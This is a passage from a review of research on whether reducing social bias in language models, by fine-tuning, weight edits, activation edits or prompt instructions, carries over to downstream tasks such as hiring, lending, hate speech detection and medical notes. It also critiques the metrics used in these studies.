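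To explain why some of the repair survives fine-tuning, which can change every weight, Jin and colleagues examined how strongly small changes in the weights would alter the importance of group names. In the repaired model, both the importance and its sensitivity to such changes were low, so the first steps of fine-tuning hardly affected it. Freezing the encoder to preserve the repair had mixed results. On Stormfront, it raised the gap from 6.86 to 8.24 and reduced F1 from 56 to 47 on a 100-point scale. Jin and colleagues suggest that a frozen encoder leaves the classifier too little flexibility, so it relies on simple cues. On GHC, freezing reduced the gap, again with some loss of F1.

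### Editing the model before it learns a task

Steed and colleagues also started from RoBERTa, but they altered it without training it on a labelled task. Their main tool was SentDebias, a method that finds directions along which the model's representations vary with gender and subtracts them:

h′ = h − γ Σ ⟨h, vⱼ⟩ vⱼ

Here h is the representation of a word and each vⱼ is one of the gender directions. The standard setting, γ = 1, completely removes the components of h along these directions. Steed and colleagues varied γ from −50 to 50, so they added bias as well as removing it. In other versions they put random noise into the model's word embeddings or started from random weights, with no pre-training.

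The test for intrinsic bias compared the probabilities the model assigned to sentences such as "she is a nurse" and "he is a nurse", after correcting for the probability it assigned to each pronoun in general. The test for bias in the application compared how often the fine-tuned classifier recognised people's occupations from biographies that used "she" with how often it did so from biographies that used "he".

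SentDebias reduced the intrinsic bias, but the classifier's behaviour barely changed. At every setting, a surgeon whose biography used "he" was still 1.3 times as likely to be correctly classified as one whose biography used "she". Even a model with no pre-training developed much the same disparities across occupations, so the biographies alone must have been enough to produce them. In the second task, detecting toxic comments, noise or the absence of pre-training did reduce the median bias a little, but the largest biases, such as the one against the word "gay", did not shrink.

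Intrinsic and application bias did correlate in the ordinary model, at 0.43 for occupations and 0.59 for toxic comments. Steed and colleagues wanted to know whether the base model was responsible or whether both biases reflected similar patterns in the pre-training and task data. For occupations, they fitted

log(recognition ratio) = β₀ + β₁ × intrinsic bias + β₂ × share of biographies with "she" + controls

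where the recognition ratio divides the classifier's success rate for "she" biographies by its rate for "he" biographies. If the base model were mainly responsible, β₁ should be the larger effect. Instead, a 10% rise in the share of "she" biographies in an occupation went with a 6.5% rise in the ratio, while a cut in intrinsic bias as large as the one SentDebias achieved for nurses went with a rise of only 0.5%. For toxic comments, the base model mattered more. An increase of one standard deviation in its negative associations with a group went with 3.7% more false alarms, compared with 6.3% for a 10% rise in toxic mentions of the group in the task data.

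Balancing the task data hardly worked either. When Steed and colleagues evened out the numbers of "he" and "she" biographies within each occupation, the pattern of bias across occupations stayed almost the same, with a correlation of 0.94 between the original and balanced results. The share of "she" biographies is only a proxy for many differences in how people write about men and women, which balancing the numbers doesn't remove.

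In toxic comment classification, removing every mention of a group from the task data reduced bias only in a model without pre-training. The pre-trained classifier labelled the single word "gay" as toxic, and Steed and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa had picked up the association from insults on the web. This counts against simple data cleaning by application builders and limits the case for ignoring the base model, because a stereotype that builders delete from the task data can still come back from pre-training.

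The two teams' results may differ because their debiasing methods do. Jin and colleagues retrained the whole encoder on a labeled task, so it learned, for example, that a group's name alone should not trigger a hate speech warning, which applies directly to other hate speech datasets. SentDebias removes an association from the model's representations without training the model on a task, and the model can then relearn the link between surgeons and men from other words in the biographies during fine-tuning. The pronoun result fits this explanation, since biographies and pronoun puzzles involve the same stereotype in different tasks. However, the explanation is still an inference, because neither team tried the other's method on its own data. Subtracting the effect of extra training from Jin and colleagues' figures also narrows the gap between the two teams' results.

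### Keeping the repair separate from the task

One way to keep fine-tuning from overwriting a repair is to store the repair in parameters that fine-tuning doesn't change. Agarwal, Veerubhotla and Bansal (2023) tried this with BERT in *PEFTDebias*. They trained a small added module on text with gendered or racial words swapped, then froze the module and fine-tuned the rest of the model on the task. Their modules included adapters, LoRA (compact updates to existing weights) and prompt tuning, which learns a short sequence of values to place before the input.

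When both stages used the same dataset, prompt tuning worked best. It reduced the average gender gap in recognising occupations from 13.05 to 11.98 and the false alarm gap in hate speech detection from 1.01 to 0.54. Adapters and LoRA slightly increased the occupation gap, to 13.22 and 13.67, even though both had improved the model's scores on two intrinsic tests of gender bias.

Results are weaker when the frozen module is moved to a new dataset, which is a case of artefact transfer. One test used pairs of sentences in which an occupation reveals nothing about a person's gender, so the right answer is "neutral". BERT gave that answer 2% of the time with ordinary fine-tuning, 21% with the prompt-tuned module, and 1–2% with every other method. On a new hate speech collection, the false alarm gap was 0.34 with no fix and 0.31–0.34 with one. On template sentences, the fixes reduced the gap from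 0.03 to 0.01 or less, but there was little bias to remove.

Agarwal and colleagues describe the transferred modules as comparable to full fine-tuning and conclude that they work across datasets. Comparable accuracy is a good result, but the fully fine-tuned model had not been debiased, so comparable bias means that most of the modules did very little to reduce it. The evidence for transfer comes mainly from prompt tuning on one test, where the model still gave the wrong answer 79% of the time.

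Swapping gendered words can produce unnatural sentences, and training on them can make a model worse at ordinary language. To avoid this, *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (Parihar, Parde and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger model, Llama 3 8B, to rewrite each swapped sentence with more context. It then measures how uncertain the smaller, biased model is about the meaning of each rewritten sentence, discards those with the highest uncertainty (30%, for example), and fine-tunes that model on the rest.

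They report less gender bias with no loss of language ability. They tested five models for intrinsic bias, but only BERT and GPT-2 for bias in applications. The results for Llama 3.2 1B, the newest of the five, therefore cover only the model's own associations. Such scores have often failed to predict behaviour in a task, so they are weak evidence that the repair would help a product built on that model.

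### What happens when builders only write a prompt

Prompting leaves the weights alone, so one might expect more of a model's original bias to survive than after fine-tuning. Sivakumar and colleagues tested this in Llama 3 (8B and 70B), Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B. They used WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences that each contain two occupations and a pronoun. To avoid comparing unlike measures, they used one formula throughout:

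selection bias of an occupation = rate of choosing it with a male pronoun − rate of choosing it with a female pronoun

A model's overall selection bias is the average of the absolute values over 40 occupations, where zero is ideal. Sivakumar and colleagues computed it first from the model's continuations of a text and then from its answers to multiple-choice questions. Across occupations, the two sets of biases correlated at 0.94 or more in all four models. Using a different dataset and measure, they found correlations in one model of at least 0.98 for age but as low as 0.42 for nationality.

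These high correlations don't show how much bias remains, because a correlation ignores the overall size of the numbers. If a prompt halved the bias of every occupation, the correlation between the old and new values would be exactly 1. In Llama 3 70B, selection bias was 21.96% in the model's own continuations and 9.88% in its prompted answers, less than half as much, yet the correlation was 0.94. For Llama 3 8B, 100 worked examples that contradicted stereotypes, weighted towards the most biased occupations, cut selection bias from 27.79% to 15.13%, while the correlation stayed at 0.91. In both cases, the same occupations still lean the same way, but much of the bias has gone.

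Sivakumar and colleagues also used correlation to judge anti-bias prompts, counting a prompt as weakening bias transfer if it reduced a strong correlation (0.7 or more in either direction) to a moderate one. The table gives selection bias in percent for two of the more effective strategies, with the correlation in brackets. The placeholder strategy asks the question first with neutral words in place of the original terms, then again with the original terms restored. The reversal strategy begins with statements that invert stereotypes, for example that all flutists are men and all drummers are women.

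| Model | No anti-bias prompt | Neutral placeholders first | Reversed stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 27.79 (0.98) | 5.67 (0.69) | 18.05 (−0.62) |
| Llama 3 70B | 9.88 (0.94) | 5.98 (0.88) | 28.96 (−0.80) |
| Falcon 40B | 28.23 (0.97) | 17.98 (0.93) | 15.48 (0.87) |
| Mistral 7B | 27.79 (0.98) | 16.39 (0.95) | 15.88 (−0.56) |

The placeholder strategy reduced the amount of bias in all four models, by about 80% in Llama 3 8B and 36–41% in the others, but it worked only on Llama 3 8B when measured by correlation. Mistral's starting value is probably a copying error, since it exactly matches Llama 3 8B's, but using Mistral's result with three worked examples and no anti-bias prompt (29.15%) as the starting value would give a similar reduction. Falcon's accuracy on sentences with a clear answer fell from 93% to 77%, and some of its lower bias may reflect failures to name either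 occupation.

In Llama 3 70B, the reversal strategy changed the correlation from 0.94 to −0.80 but almost tripled the bias. The model leaned heavily against the usual stereotypes, which is no fairer to an individual than leaning towards them. The same prompt reduced bias in the other three models, so a developer could not have known its effect on Llama 3 70B without testing it there.

Plain requests for fairness reduced bias less. An earlier study, *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2024), tried eleven such prompts and reported the best one for each model. On Llama 3 8B, a request to promote gender equality reduced selection bias from 27.79% to 25.83%. Even the best prompt produced more bias than a neutral one on Llama 3 70B (11.81% against 9.88%) and Falcon (29.72% against 28.23%). With three worked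 examples that contradicted stereotypes added, the prompts reduced bias in Llama 3 70B but increased it in Mistral. Asking for a misogynistic answer had a larger effect, raising the bias of Llama 3 70B to 18.48%. These tests are all short language puzzles, so they do not establish how similar instructions perform in hiring.

Most of the bias that remained after prompting was in sentences where the pronoun could refer to either person. For these sentences, Llama 3 8B's selection bias was 46% when it continued a text and 49% when it answered a prompt. Where grammar determined which person the pronoun referred to, prompting reduced the bias from 28% to 7%.

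Sivakumar and colleagues tried repairing the model itself only in the small Mistral trial mentioned earlier. They looked for the attention heads (the parts of a model that determine which earlier words it draws on) that responded most unevenly to gendered pairs of words. Replacing the output of the ten most biased heads with average values reduced selection bias from 34% to 27%, but replacing twenty reduced it only to 31%. They measured bias in the model's own continuations and did not report how the edited model answered prompted questions.

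Tests of newer models give a reason to doubt that an association will always affect decisions. In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) tested eight newer models with Chilean surnames, some of which suggest an upper-class family. He first asked each model to divide 100 points among levels of university prestige and types of secondary school for a person with a given surname. He then asked it to score applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid, using profiles identical except for the name.

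Gemini 3.6 Flash rated elite surnames 62 points higher in status than common ones, but its scores for applicants with the two kinds of surname were practically equal. In five of the eight models, the difference in applicant scores was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation, and no model showed a clear and sizeable advantage for elite names. Across the models, the correlation between the difference in status ratings and the difference in applicant scores was 0.20, but eight models are too few to rule out a real link. Across 80 combinations of model and surname pair, the correlation was 0.07.

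These results look very different from the correlations of 0.94 and above in WinoBias, but the tasks differ too. Each applicant's profile contained four kinds of relevant evidence, whereas half of the WinoBias sentences give the model no cue except the stereotype. A high correlation was also unlikely because the decisions contained so little bias to predict. Abdullah X did not try to remove any associations, but removing them from Gemini could hardly have made these decisions fairer, because the decisions were already almost equal.

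## Whether anti-bias instructions and internal edits hold in realistic decisions

The easiest general mitigation to apply is a sentence in the prompt telling the model not to discriminate. Such sentences had small and inconsistent effects on short language puzzles, but early results on decisions about people looked much better. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested Claude 2.0, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had a language model write 70 scenarios, each about a paragraph long, in which someone must make a decision such as whether to offer a person a job, a mortgage or a visa. "Yes" was always the better outcome for that person. They used each scenario with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups, for a total of 9,450 questions.

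Their discrimination score compares how strongly the model leans towards "yes" for a group and for a 60-year-old white man:

score = average of log(p / (1 − p)) for the group − the same average for the 60-year-old white man

Here p is the probability of "yes", and a score of zero means no difference. If the white man has a 50% chance of a "yes", a score of 1 means the other group has a 73% chance.

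Without anti-bias instructions, Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and racial minorities, and disfavoured people over 60. Two instructions reduced the average discrimination score to about 0.15. One said that discrimination is illegal. The other said that the profile included demographic details only because of a technical quirk, and asked the model to decide as if they had been removed. The new decisions still correlated at about 0.92 with the original ones, so the model had not started giving everyone the same answer.

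A score of 0.15 raises a 50% chance to about 54%, but it raises a 95% chance by less than one percentage point. The remaining bias therefore matters mostly for borderline applicants. Tamkin and colleagues also warned that the results could change if people gave a model longer documents, such as résumés.

### Adding an employer to the prompt

Karvonen and Marks tested this with real résumés from the information technology sector, 111 of them for the open models. They gave each résumé names and pronouns that suggested a Black or White man or woman, and asked the model whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt contained one of their four anti-bias instructions:

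- a reminder that discrimination is illegal;
- a warning from Tamkin and colleagues against favouring or disfavouring any group;
- a request to check for hidden assumptions;
- a long statement about equal opportunity.

They then added details an employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. The table gives results for Meta with and without these details, averaged over the four instructions. A positive gap means the model chose Black candidates for interview more often than White ones.

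| Model | Gap without details (points) | Gap with details (points) | Interview rate without details | Interview rate with details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 2.0 | 11.6 | 87% | 40% |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 86% | 53% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.2 | 8.9 | 84% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 | 80% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 1.2 | 6.6 | 75% | 59% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.9 | 93% | 83% |
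| Gemma-2 27B | 0.4 | 2.1 | 95% | 80% |

Gender gaps were usually smaller and favoured women. Phrases on Meta's careers page that praise varied backgrounds might have encouraged the models to favour minorities, but the gaps in the three commercial models stayed about the same when Karvonen and Marks deleted those phrases.

The interview rates suggest part of the explanation. A model that accepts nearly everyone has little room to treat groups differently, and the added details made every model more selective, so they may have exposed some bias that was already there. Selectivity can't explain everything, because Mistral's gap also grew on the log-odds scale, which corrects for this effect, from about 0.2 to 0.5. Either way, a test that most candidates pass poorly predicts how a model will behave when few do.

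The best instruction also depended on the model. With Meta's details, the request to check for hidden assumptions left the smallest racial gap of the four instructions in Gemini (5.4 points) and Gemma-3 12B (7.2), but the largest in Mistral (14.9) and GPT-4o (9.6). The warning from Tamkin and colleagues left a gap of only 4.1 points in Mistral. A firm that chose the instruction that worked best on one model and then switched models could end up with the worst of the four.

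Karvonen and Marks included an anti-bias instruction in every prompt, so they could not measure whether or how much the instructions narrowed the gaps. They found that substantial gaps remain in realistic prompts despite the instructions, which is enough to rule out relying on instructions alone.

When the prompt included Meta's details, asking the models to explain their reasoning before answering almost eliminated Gemini's racial gap but reduced GPT-4o's only from 6.6 to 3.9 points. When the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the gaps rose to 7.4 points in Gemini and 4.6 in GPT-4o.

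Karvonen and Marks searched the explanations for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, but found none that mentioned race or gender. They also looked at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the candidate's identity changed. In one case, it accepted "Tamika Williams" on the grounds that her skills from government work would transfer to the private sector, but rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly for lacking experience at a modern technology company. Each explanation sounds reasonable alone, so an employer would have to compare decisions on matched résumés to notice the bias.

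In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) found that the size and even the direction of a gender gap can depend on the question. Given identical résumés, the models were on average 14% more likely to hire women than men, yet most of them recommended lower pay for women. Neither a statement about diversity and fairness nor a request for reasons reduced bias consistently. Asking for reasons also made the models up to 40% less likely to hire anyone. The tests come from a 2024 thesis and cover older models, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2.

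However, their measure of bias is 1 minus the p-value of a statistical test, so it reflects how confidently one can detect a difference, not how large the difference is. With a large enough sample, an instruction could halve a pay gap and barely change the score.

### Instructions in mortgage decisions

In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested models on lending rather than hiring, with a less direct signal of race. They gave four small open models 8,373 real US mortgage applications from neighbourhoods with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. Each model received every application twice, once with the real neighbourhood's relative income and percentage of minority residents, and once with the figures for a mostly White neighbourhood of similar relative income in the same metropolitan area. Everything about the applicant stayed the same.

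Three of the four models rejected the minority-neighbourhood version of the loan application more often. This is the opposite of the hiring results, so a developer can't assume that a model that favours Black candidates for jobs will also favour Black neighbourhoods for loans.

Agarwal and colleagues tried three instructions: a reminder of fair-lending law, an explicit order to ignore the neighbourhood, and a role as a fair-lending examiner. None of them reduced the gap in rejection rates in all four models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the order to ignore the neighbourhood reduced the gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but the examiner role increased it to 14.1. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the examiner role reduced the gap from 4.1 to 3.8 points, but the order to ignore the neighbourhood increased it to 4.6 and the legal reminder increased it to 6.8.

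The instructions also changed the reasons that models gave for rejection. US lenders choose from nine standard reasons, including the vague "Other". Agarwal and colleagues made 60 comparisons across models, states and groups, using only applications that a model had rejected in both versions. Without an instruction, models gave "Other" significantly more often for minority neighbourhoods in 20 comparisons. With the legal reminder, they did so in 35. An applicant who learns that their debts are too high can pay some off or dispute the figure, but one who is told only "Other" doesn't know what to correct.

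The applications in the experiment lacked credit scores, so the models may have relied more on the neighbourhood than they would with a full file. Agarwal and colleagues also put every prompt in one chat format instead of the format each model had learned in training. They placed the anti-bias text in the system message, and the unfamiliar format could weaken instructions there. The study is therefore better evidence that an instruction's effect varies between models than that these instructions would fail in a finished product.

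### Where the hiring gaps come from

Tamkin and colleagues suspected that Claude's preference for women and minorities came from post-training. For instance, the model might have generalized too broadly from examples meant to counter racism and sexism. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested this in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* by comparing ten models before and after post-training.

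Post-training increased the advantage for women by 396%, the advantage for Black candidates by 413%, and the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%. Across the 20 post-trained models in the wider study, women were 13% more likely to be chosen than otherwise identical men, Black candidates were 8% more likely to be chosen than White candidates, and disabled candidates were 6% less likely to be chosen than others.

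The percentages look alarming partly because pre-trained models hardly respond to anything in an application. Post-training also increased the weight on qualifications by 235–352%. The weight on race and gender grew only a little faster than that, and the disability penalty grew more slowly. Post-training made the models better at judging candidates, but they still responded to race, gender and disability. A developer who wants equal treatment would have to train for it specifically.

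Some newer models come close to treating candidates equally. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models, with no anti-bias instruction, on about 24,000 pairs of applications for real job postings. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, chose White candidates 2.1 percentage points more often than Black candidates. The 13 models from 2024 or later either favoured Black candidates, by up to 3.0 points, or showed no significant racial gap. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

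The apparent reversal between generations depends on a single model from 2023. The prompts also included only the employer, job title, location and date, with no culture statement or limit on how many candidates to accept. Models in the earlier experiments looked fair under similarly simple conditions, so GPT-5.4-mini would need to be tested with those details added before an employer could rely on it.

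### Moving race and gender to a midpoint

Unlike an instruction to ignore race, an internal edit tries to prevent the model from using race at all. Karvonen and Marks applied *affine concept editing*, the midpoint edit described earlier, to every token in every layer.

A small example shows the calculation. Suppose a layer has only two numbers instead of thousands.

1. **Average each group.** The average activations are (9, 1) for texts about White people and (1, 4) for texts about Black people.
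2. **Find the direction.** The difference is (8, −3). If the two coordinates have standard deviations of 2 and 1, dividing by them gives (4, −3). Rescaled to length one, this is u = (0.8, −0.6).
3. **Find the midpoint.** The White average lies at 0.8 × 9 − 0.6 × 1 = 6.6 along u, and the Black average at 0.8 × 1 − 0.6 × 4 = −1.6. The midpoint is 2.5.
4. **Move each activation.** A résumé with a White name produces (7, 1), which lies at 5.0. The edit subtracts 2.5u and gives (5, 2.5). The same résumé with a Black name produces (3, 4), which lies at 0. The edit adds 2.5u and also gives (5, 2.5).

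Later layers then receive the same numbers for both names, though in a real model the two versions may also differ in ways the direction does not capture.

The next table gives the results with Meta's details, again averaged over the four instructions. Positive gaps favour Black or female candidates. The last column gives the change in score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | Race gap, before and after (points) | Gender gap, before and after (points) | Largest gap under any one instruction after the edit (points) | Change on MMLU (points) |
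|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 → −0.6 | 6.8 → 2.4 | 4.1 | −0.10 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 → 0.3 | 2.6 → 0.7 | 5.4 | −3.71 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.9 → 0.5 | 2.1 → 1.1 | 1.8 | −1.11 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 → −0.5 | 0.4 → −0.5 | 1.4 | −0.48 |

Karvonen and Marks report gaps that are typically below 1% and always below 2.5%. These are averages, so a gap favouring women under one instruction can cancel a gap favouring men under another. In Gemma-3 12B, the edit left gender gaps of 5.4 points towards women with one instruction and 3.2 points towards men with another, both larger than before the edit. With about 220 matched pairs per instruction, one point is only about two decisions, so these gender gaps are probably partly noise. The reduction in racial bias is much clearer because the largest racial gaps were far bigger than these gender gaps.

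The edit closes the gap but also changes the overall interview rate. In Mistral, the interview rate for Black candidates fell from about 46% to 33%, close to the rate White candidates already had. In Gemma-3 12B, the rates for both groups rose to about 67%, higher than either had been before. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't explain why both rates rose in Gemma-3 12B. An employer with a fixed number of interviews would have to reset its threshold after applying the edit.

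Edits using directions from Tamkin and colleagues' short scenarios also reduced bias when the résumé had no name but mentioned an alumni network at Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black universities, or at Georgetown or Emory. Before the edit, Mistral and Gemma-3 12B each favoured candidates from the historically Black universities by 7.6 points on average. Afterwards, they favoured the Georgetown and Emory candidates by 1.0 and 2.2 points, respectively. In a third test, with General Motors as the employer and a top-10% rule, the edit reduced average racial gaps from 2.5–5.8 points to below 1.

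Each model had its own directions, so these successes show artefact transfer between datasets, not between models. Karvonen and Marks did not fit a direction to the résumés for comparison, so we cannot calculate how much of a direct fix's effect the transferred directions retained. A firm that uses GPT-4o or Claude through an interface would need the provider to apply the edit.

### A race representation that depended on the prompt

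Other researchers had less success moving an edit between settings. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, had Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B assess invented applicants for university places and jobs, with names that suggested one of four racial groups. Their bias score measures how much the decision varies when only the group changes. It runs from 0, where all four groups always get the same answer, to 50.

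Instructions worked badly in these small models. For university admissions, telling Gemma not to discriminate raised its bias score from 13.5 to 19.6. Telling it to disregard affirmative action lowered the score to zero, but only because Gemma then rejected every applicant. Several instructions made LLaMA accept almost everyone, which would also look excellent if judged by the bias score alone.

For their internal edit, Nguyen and Tan trained a *race subspace*, a set of directions that carry the effect of a name on the decision. They took the activations for two applicants, replaced the first applicant's values in the subspace with the second's, and adjusted the subspace until the model decided as if the first applicant had the second's name. In Gemma, the swap produced the intended decision up to 85% of the time. To reduce bias, they gave all applicants the same average values in the subspace,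 which lowered Gemma's bias score from 13.5 to 5.8 in admissions and from 8.6 to 5.3 in hiring.

They then took a subspace trained on admissions and tried it in three new settings:

- **From admissions to hiring.** Gemma's score fell from 7.3 to 2.7, with little change in how many applicants it accepted. However, removing a random subspace of the same size also reduced it to 4.0, so much of the improvement may have had nothing to do with race.
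- **From a paragraph to a bulleted list.** The score fell from 9.5 to 3.1, but the acceptance rate fell from about 41% to 4%.
- **From names to explicitly stated race.** The score fell from 22.3 to 4.8. Averaging all of that layer's activations, with no attempt to isolate race, did almost as well, at 5.1.

In LLaMA, the subspace did not usefully reduce bias in any of the new settings. The difference between the two teams' results is surprising because moving from short scenarios to full résumés seems like a bigger change than turning a paragraph into a list. Several differences in their methods might explain it.

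| | Karvonen and Marks | Nguyen and Tan |
|---|---|---|
| How they found race | Subtracted one group's average activations from the other's | Trained a subspace to reproduce a name's effect on decisions |
| Size of the edit | One direction for race and one for gender | 500 of 2,048 dimensions in Gemma, 1,000 of 3,072 in LLaMA |
| Where they applied it | Every layer and every fragment of text | One layer, at the last fragment before the answer |
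| New value | A fixed midpoint between two groups | The average over a batch of applicants |
| Size of model | 12–27 billion weights | 2–3 billion weights |

Neither team varied these factors one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown. The size and position of the edit are perhaps the most likely causes. At the last fragment, the model is about to answer "Yes" or "No", and a subspace that covers a quarter of the dimensions probably includes much of the information the model uses to produce that answer. In the original admissions test, removing even a random subspace of this size made Gemma reject everyone. Removing a single direction takes out much less. Larger models may also represent race more consistently across prompts, but testing this would require making the same edit in both small and large models.

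### Internal edits in medical notes

The closest test outside hiring used a different kind of edit. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) studied two Gemma-2 models using a *sparse autoencoder*, an additional network that splits a model's activations into thousands of features, each ideally representing one concept. They found a feature that activated when hospital notes mentioned that a patient was Black. It also activated on mentions of cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

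They first asked the models to invent patients with a given condition. For cocaine abuse, 88% of the smaller model's patients were Black. An instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced this to 64%, and switching off the feature reduced it to 46%. The edit also worked better than the instruction for the other two conditions they tested.

With real hospital notes, the order reversed, and an instruction reduced bias more than an internal edit. Ahsan and Wallace added a race to each note, asked whether the patient was at risk of a condition, and compared how strongly the model leaned towards "yes" for the Black and white versions. They also used written scenarios in which a doctor should prescribe pain relief. Switching off a wider set of race features made no difference in three of five tests and only a slight one in the other two. For uterine fibroids, it reduced the gap in log-odds by 0.05, from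 0.51. A simple instruction not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap significantly in four of the five tests, though it overcorrected for cocaine abuse.

Ahsan and Wallace switched off selected features in the middle of the network, whereas affine concept editing moves activations to a midpoint in every layer, so their result is not a failed replication of that method. Extending their edit to five layers did not help either. They suggest that in detailed notes, a model's representation of race may be spread out and mixed with medical concepts, which makes it hard to remove race without damaging the medical concepts. If they are right, results on résumés may be a poor guide to medicine, where a patient's background is more closely linked to the facts of the case.

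### Equal hiring rates with unequal representations

A model may represent candidates unequally even when it makes equal decisions about them. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) built a direction for expertise by comparing activations for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" with those for sentences by beginners. They gave three open models a version of the hiring task from Karvonen and Marks.

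Moving activations along this direction changed whom the models hired. Gemma-2 2B accepted 50% of candidates normally, 75% when Fuentes and Mueller shifted its activations towards expertise, and 25% when they shifted them the other way. Hiring rates did not differ significantly between racial or gender groups, but the groups did differ significantly in their positions along directions that influence hiring. Fuentes and Mueller argue that these differences could affect decisions under other conditions, such as after further fine-tuning, and that tests of outputs alone would miss them.

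This warning should be treated with caution. In Llama 3 8B, rejected candidates often scored higher on expertise than accepted ones, so the direction may not measure exactly expertise. The tests on Chilean surnames also showed that a model can hold strong associations about status and still score applicants almost equally. Fuentes and Mueller did not add a company description or a strict limit on interviews, the changes that exposed gaps in other models. Repeating their test with these changes on the same résumés would show whether candidates whom a model represents as less expert lose out when it becomes more selective.

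## Whether reducing one bias carries over to other groups, languages and models

The hiring and lending experiments mainly measured the biases that the fixes were meant to reduce. A general fix that reduces gender bias in a shared model should also reduce religious bias, or at least not increase it. It should also help people who write in other languages, such as Turkish, and the same method should work on the next model.

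In an early study, *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021) tested five debiasing techniques on BERT, GPT-2 and two other models of that period, refitting each one for gender, race and religion. The techniques worked less consistently for race and religion than for gender. One of them trains a classifier to predict a property such as gender from the model's representations, removes the information the classifier used, and repeats the process. On one test, it reduced BERT's preference for gender stereotypes from 57% to 51%, where 50% is ideal. When refitted for race, it raised BERT's preference for racial stereotypes from 62% to 68%.

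### How StereoSet scores work

Much of the evidence since then comes from StereoSet, a set of English examples about gender, profession, race and religion. One example begins "My neighbor is Hispanic" and offers three continuations: "He doesn't speak English" (the stereotype), "He went to college and is a teacher" (its opposite) and "Dogs have funny tails" (unrelated). The model doesn't choose between them in words. Researchers compute the probability it gives to each continuation, and from these they calculate two percentages:

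- The **stereotype score** (SS) is the share of examples in which the stereotype is more probable than its opposite. The ideal is 50.
- The **language modelling score** (LMS) is the share in which at least one of the two relevant continuations is more probable than the unrelated one. The ideal is 100.

A third score, ICAT, combines them:

ICAT = LMS × min(SS, 100 − SS) / 50

Suppose a model has an SS of 60 and an LMS of 90, which gives an ICAT of 90 × 40/50 = 72. If a fix lowers the SS to 55 and the LMS to 80, the ICAT is still 80 × 45/50 = 72. The fix has halved the excess preference for stereotypes, but the loss of coherence has cancelled the gain in the score.

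The LMS matters because a model that picks continuations at random has a perfect SS of 50. Meade and colleagues found a similar problem in GPT-2. SentDebias, the editing method that Steed and colleagues later used on RoBERTa, reduced GPT-2's SS for gender from 63 to 56 but raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, from 30 to 65.

### Side effects on other biases

Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, looked for side effects systematically. They took ten open models with 1–7 billion weights and applied four techniques to each:

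- *logit steering*, which removes the part of the activations that lies along a bias direction, in one late layer;
- *activation patching*, which does the same in the last five layers;
- *BiasEdit*, which changes some of the model's weights to make stereotypes and their opposites equally probable;
- an instruction to avoid one kind of bias, with examples.

Chand and colleagues ran 160 experiments. In each one, they used a single technique to target one of StereoSet's four kinds of bias, then measured all four.

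The ICAT for the targeted bias improved significantly in only 20.6% of the experiments. For the other three kinds of bias, it worsened significantly in 31.5% of the measurements. When the target was race, the average ICAT fell by 1.70 points for race and by 3.20 for profession. A fall in ICAT can mean stronger stereotypes or a less coherent model, so another bias may not have grown in all 31.5% of the measurements. But the stereotype scores alone still show many runs in which the targeted bias shrank while others grew.

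BiasEdit lowered the SS for its target in 72.5% of runs, compared with 45% for the instruction, 42.5% for activation patching and 35% for logit steering. Chand and colleagues counted any fall as a success, so a technique that changed the score at random would succeed about half the time. The other three techniques did worse than that. BiasEdit had the advantage of training on StereoSet examples.

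The two activation edits were also fairly crude. They set the model's position along the bias direction to zero, which Karvonen and Marks had rejected as too damaging, and they used a direction from the final layer to edit earlier layers. Their failure is therefore weak evidence against more careful edits, such as moving activations to a midpoint.

Results varied widely across models, as they did when Sivakumar and colleagues tried anti-bias prompts. Averaged over techniques and targets, coherence fell in seven of the ten models, generally by more in the smaller ones. Stereotype scores rose in Gemma 2B and DeepSeek 7B, and Qwen 2.5 3B became more biased and less coherent.

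The side effects, good and bad, were largest for religion. Chand and colleagues suggest that models learn about religion from text that also concerns ethnicity, gender roles and jobs, so an edit to one affects the others. That is plausible, but their test had only 78 examples about religion, compared with 976 about race. Each example changes the religion score by 1.3 points, so some of these side effects may be noise.

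### Prompting and training compared

*BiasFreeBench* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2025) compares eight bias mitigations using the written answers of seven models rather than their probabilities, because chatbot users see only the answers. The first test uses questions from BBQ, a multiple-choice benchmark. In one question, a person who jogs and a person who uses a wheelchair share an office, and the model must say who is productive. The text gives no evidence either way, so the right answer is that one cannot tell. The second test, FairMT-Bench, consists of five-turn conversations, some of which are designed to lead the model into a stereotype.

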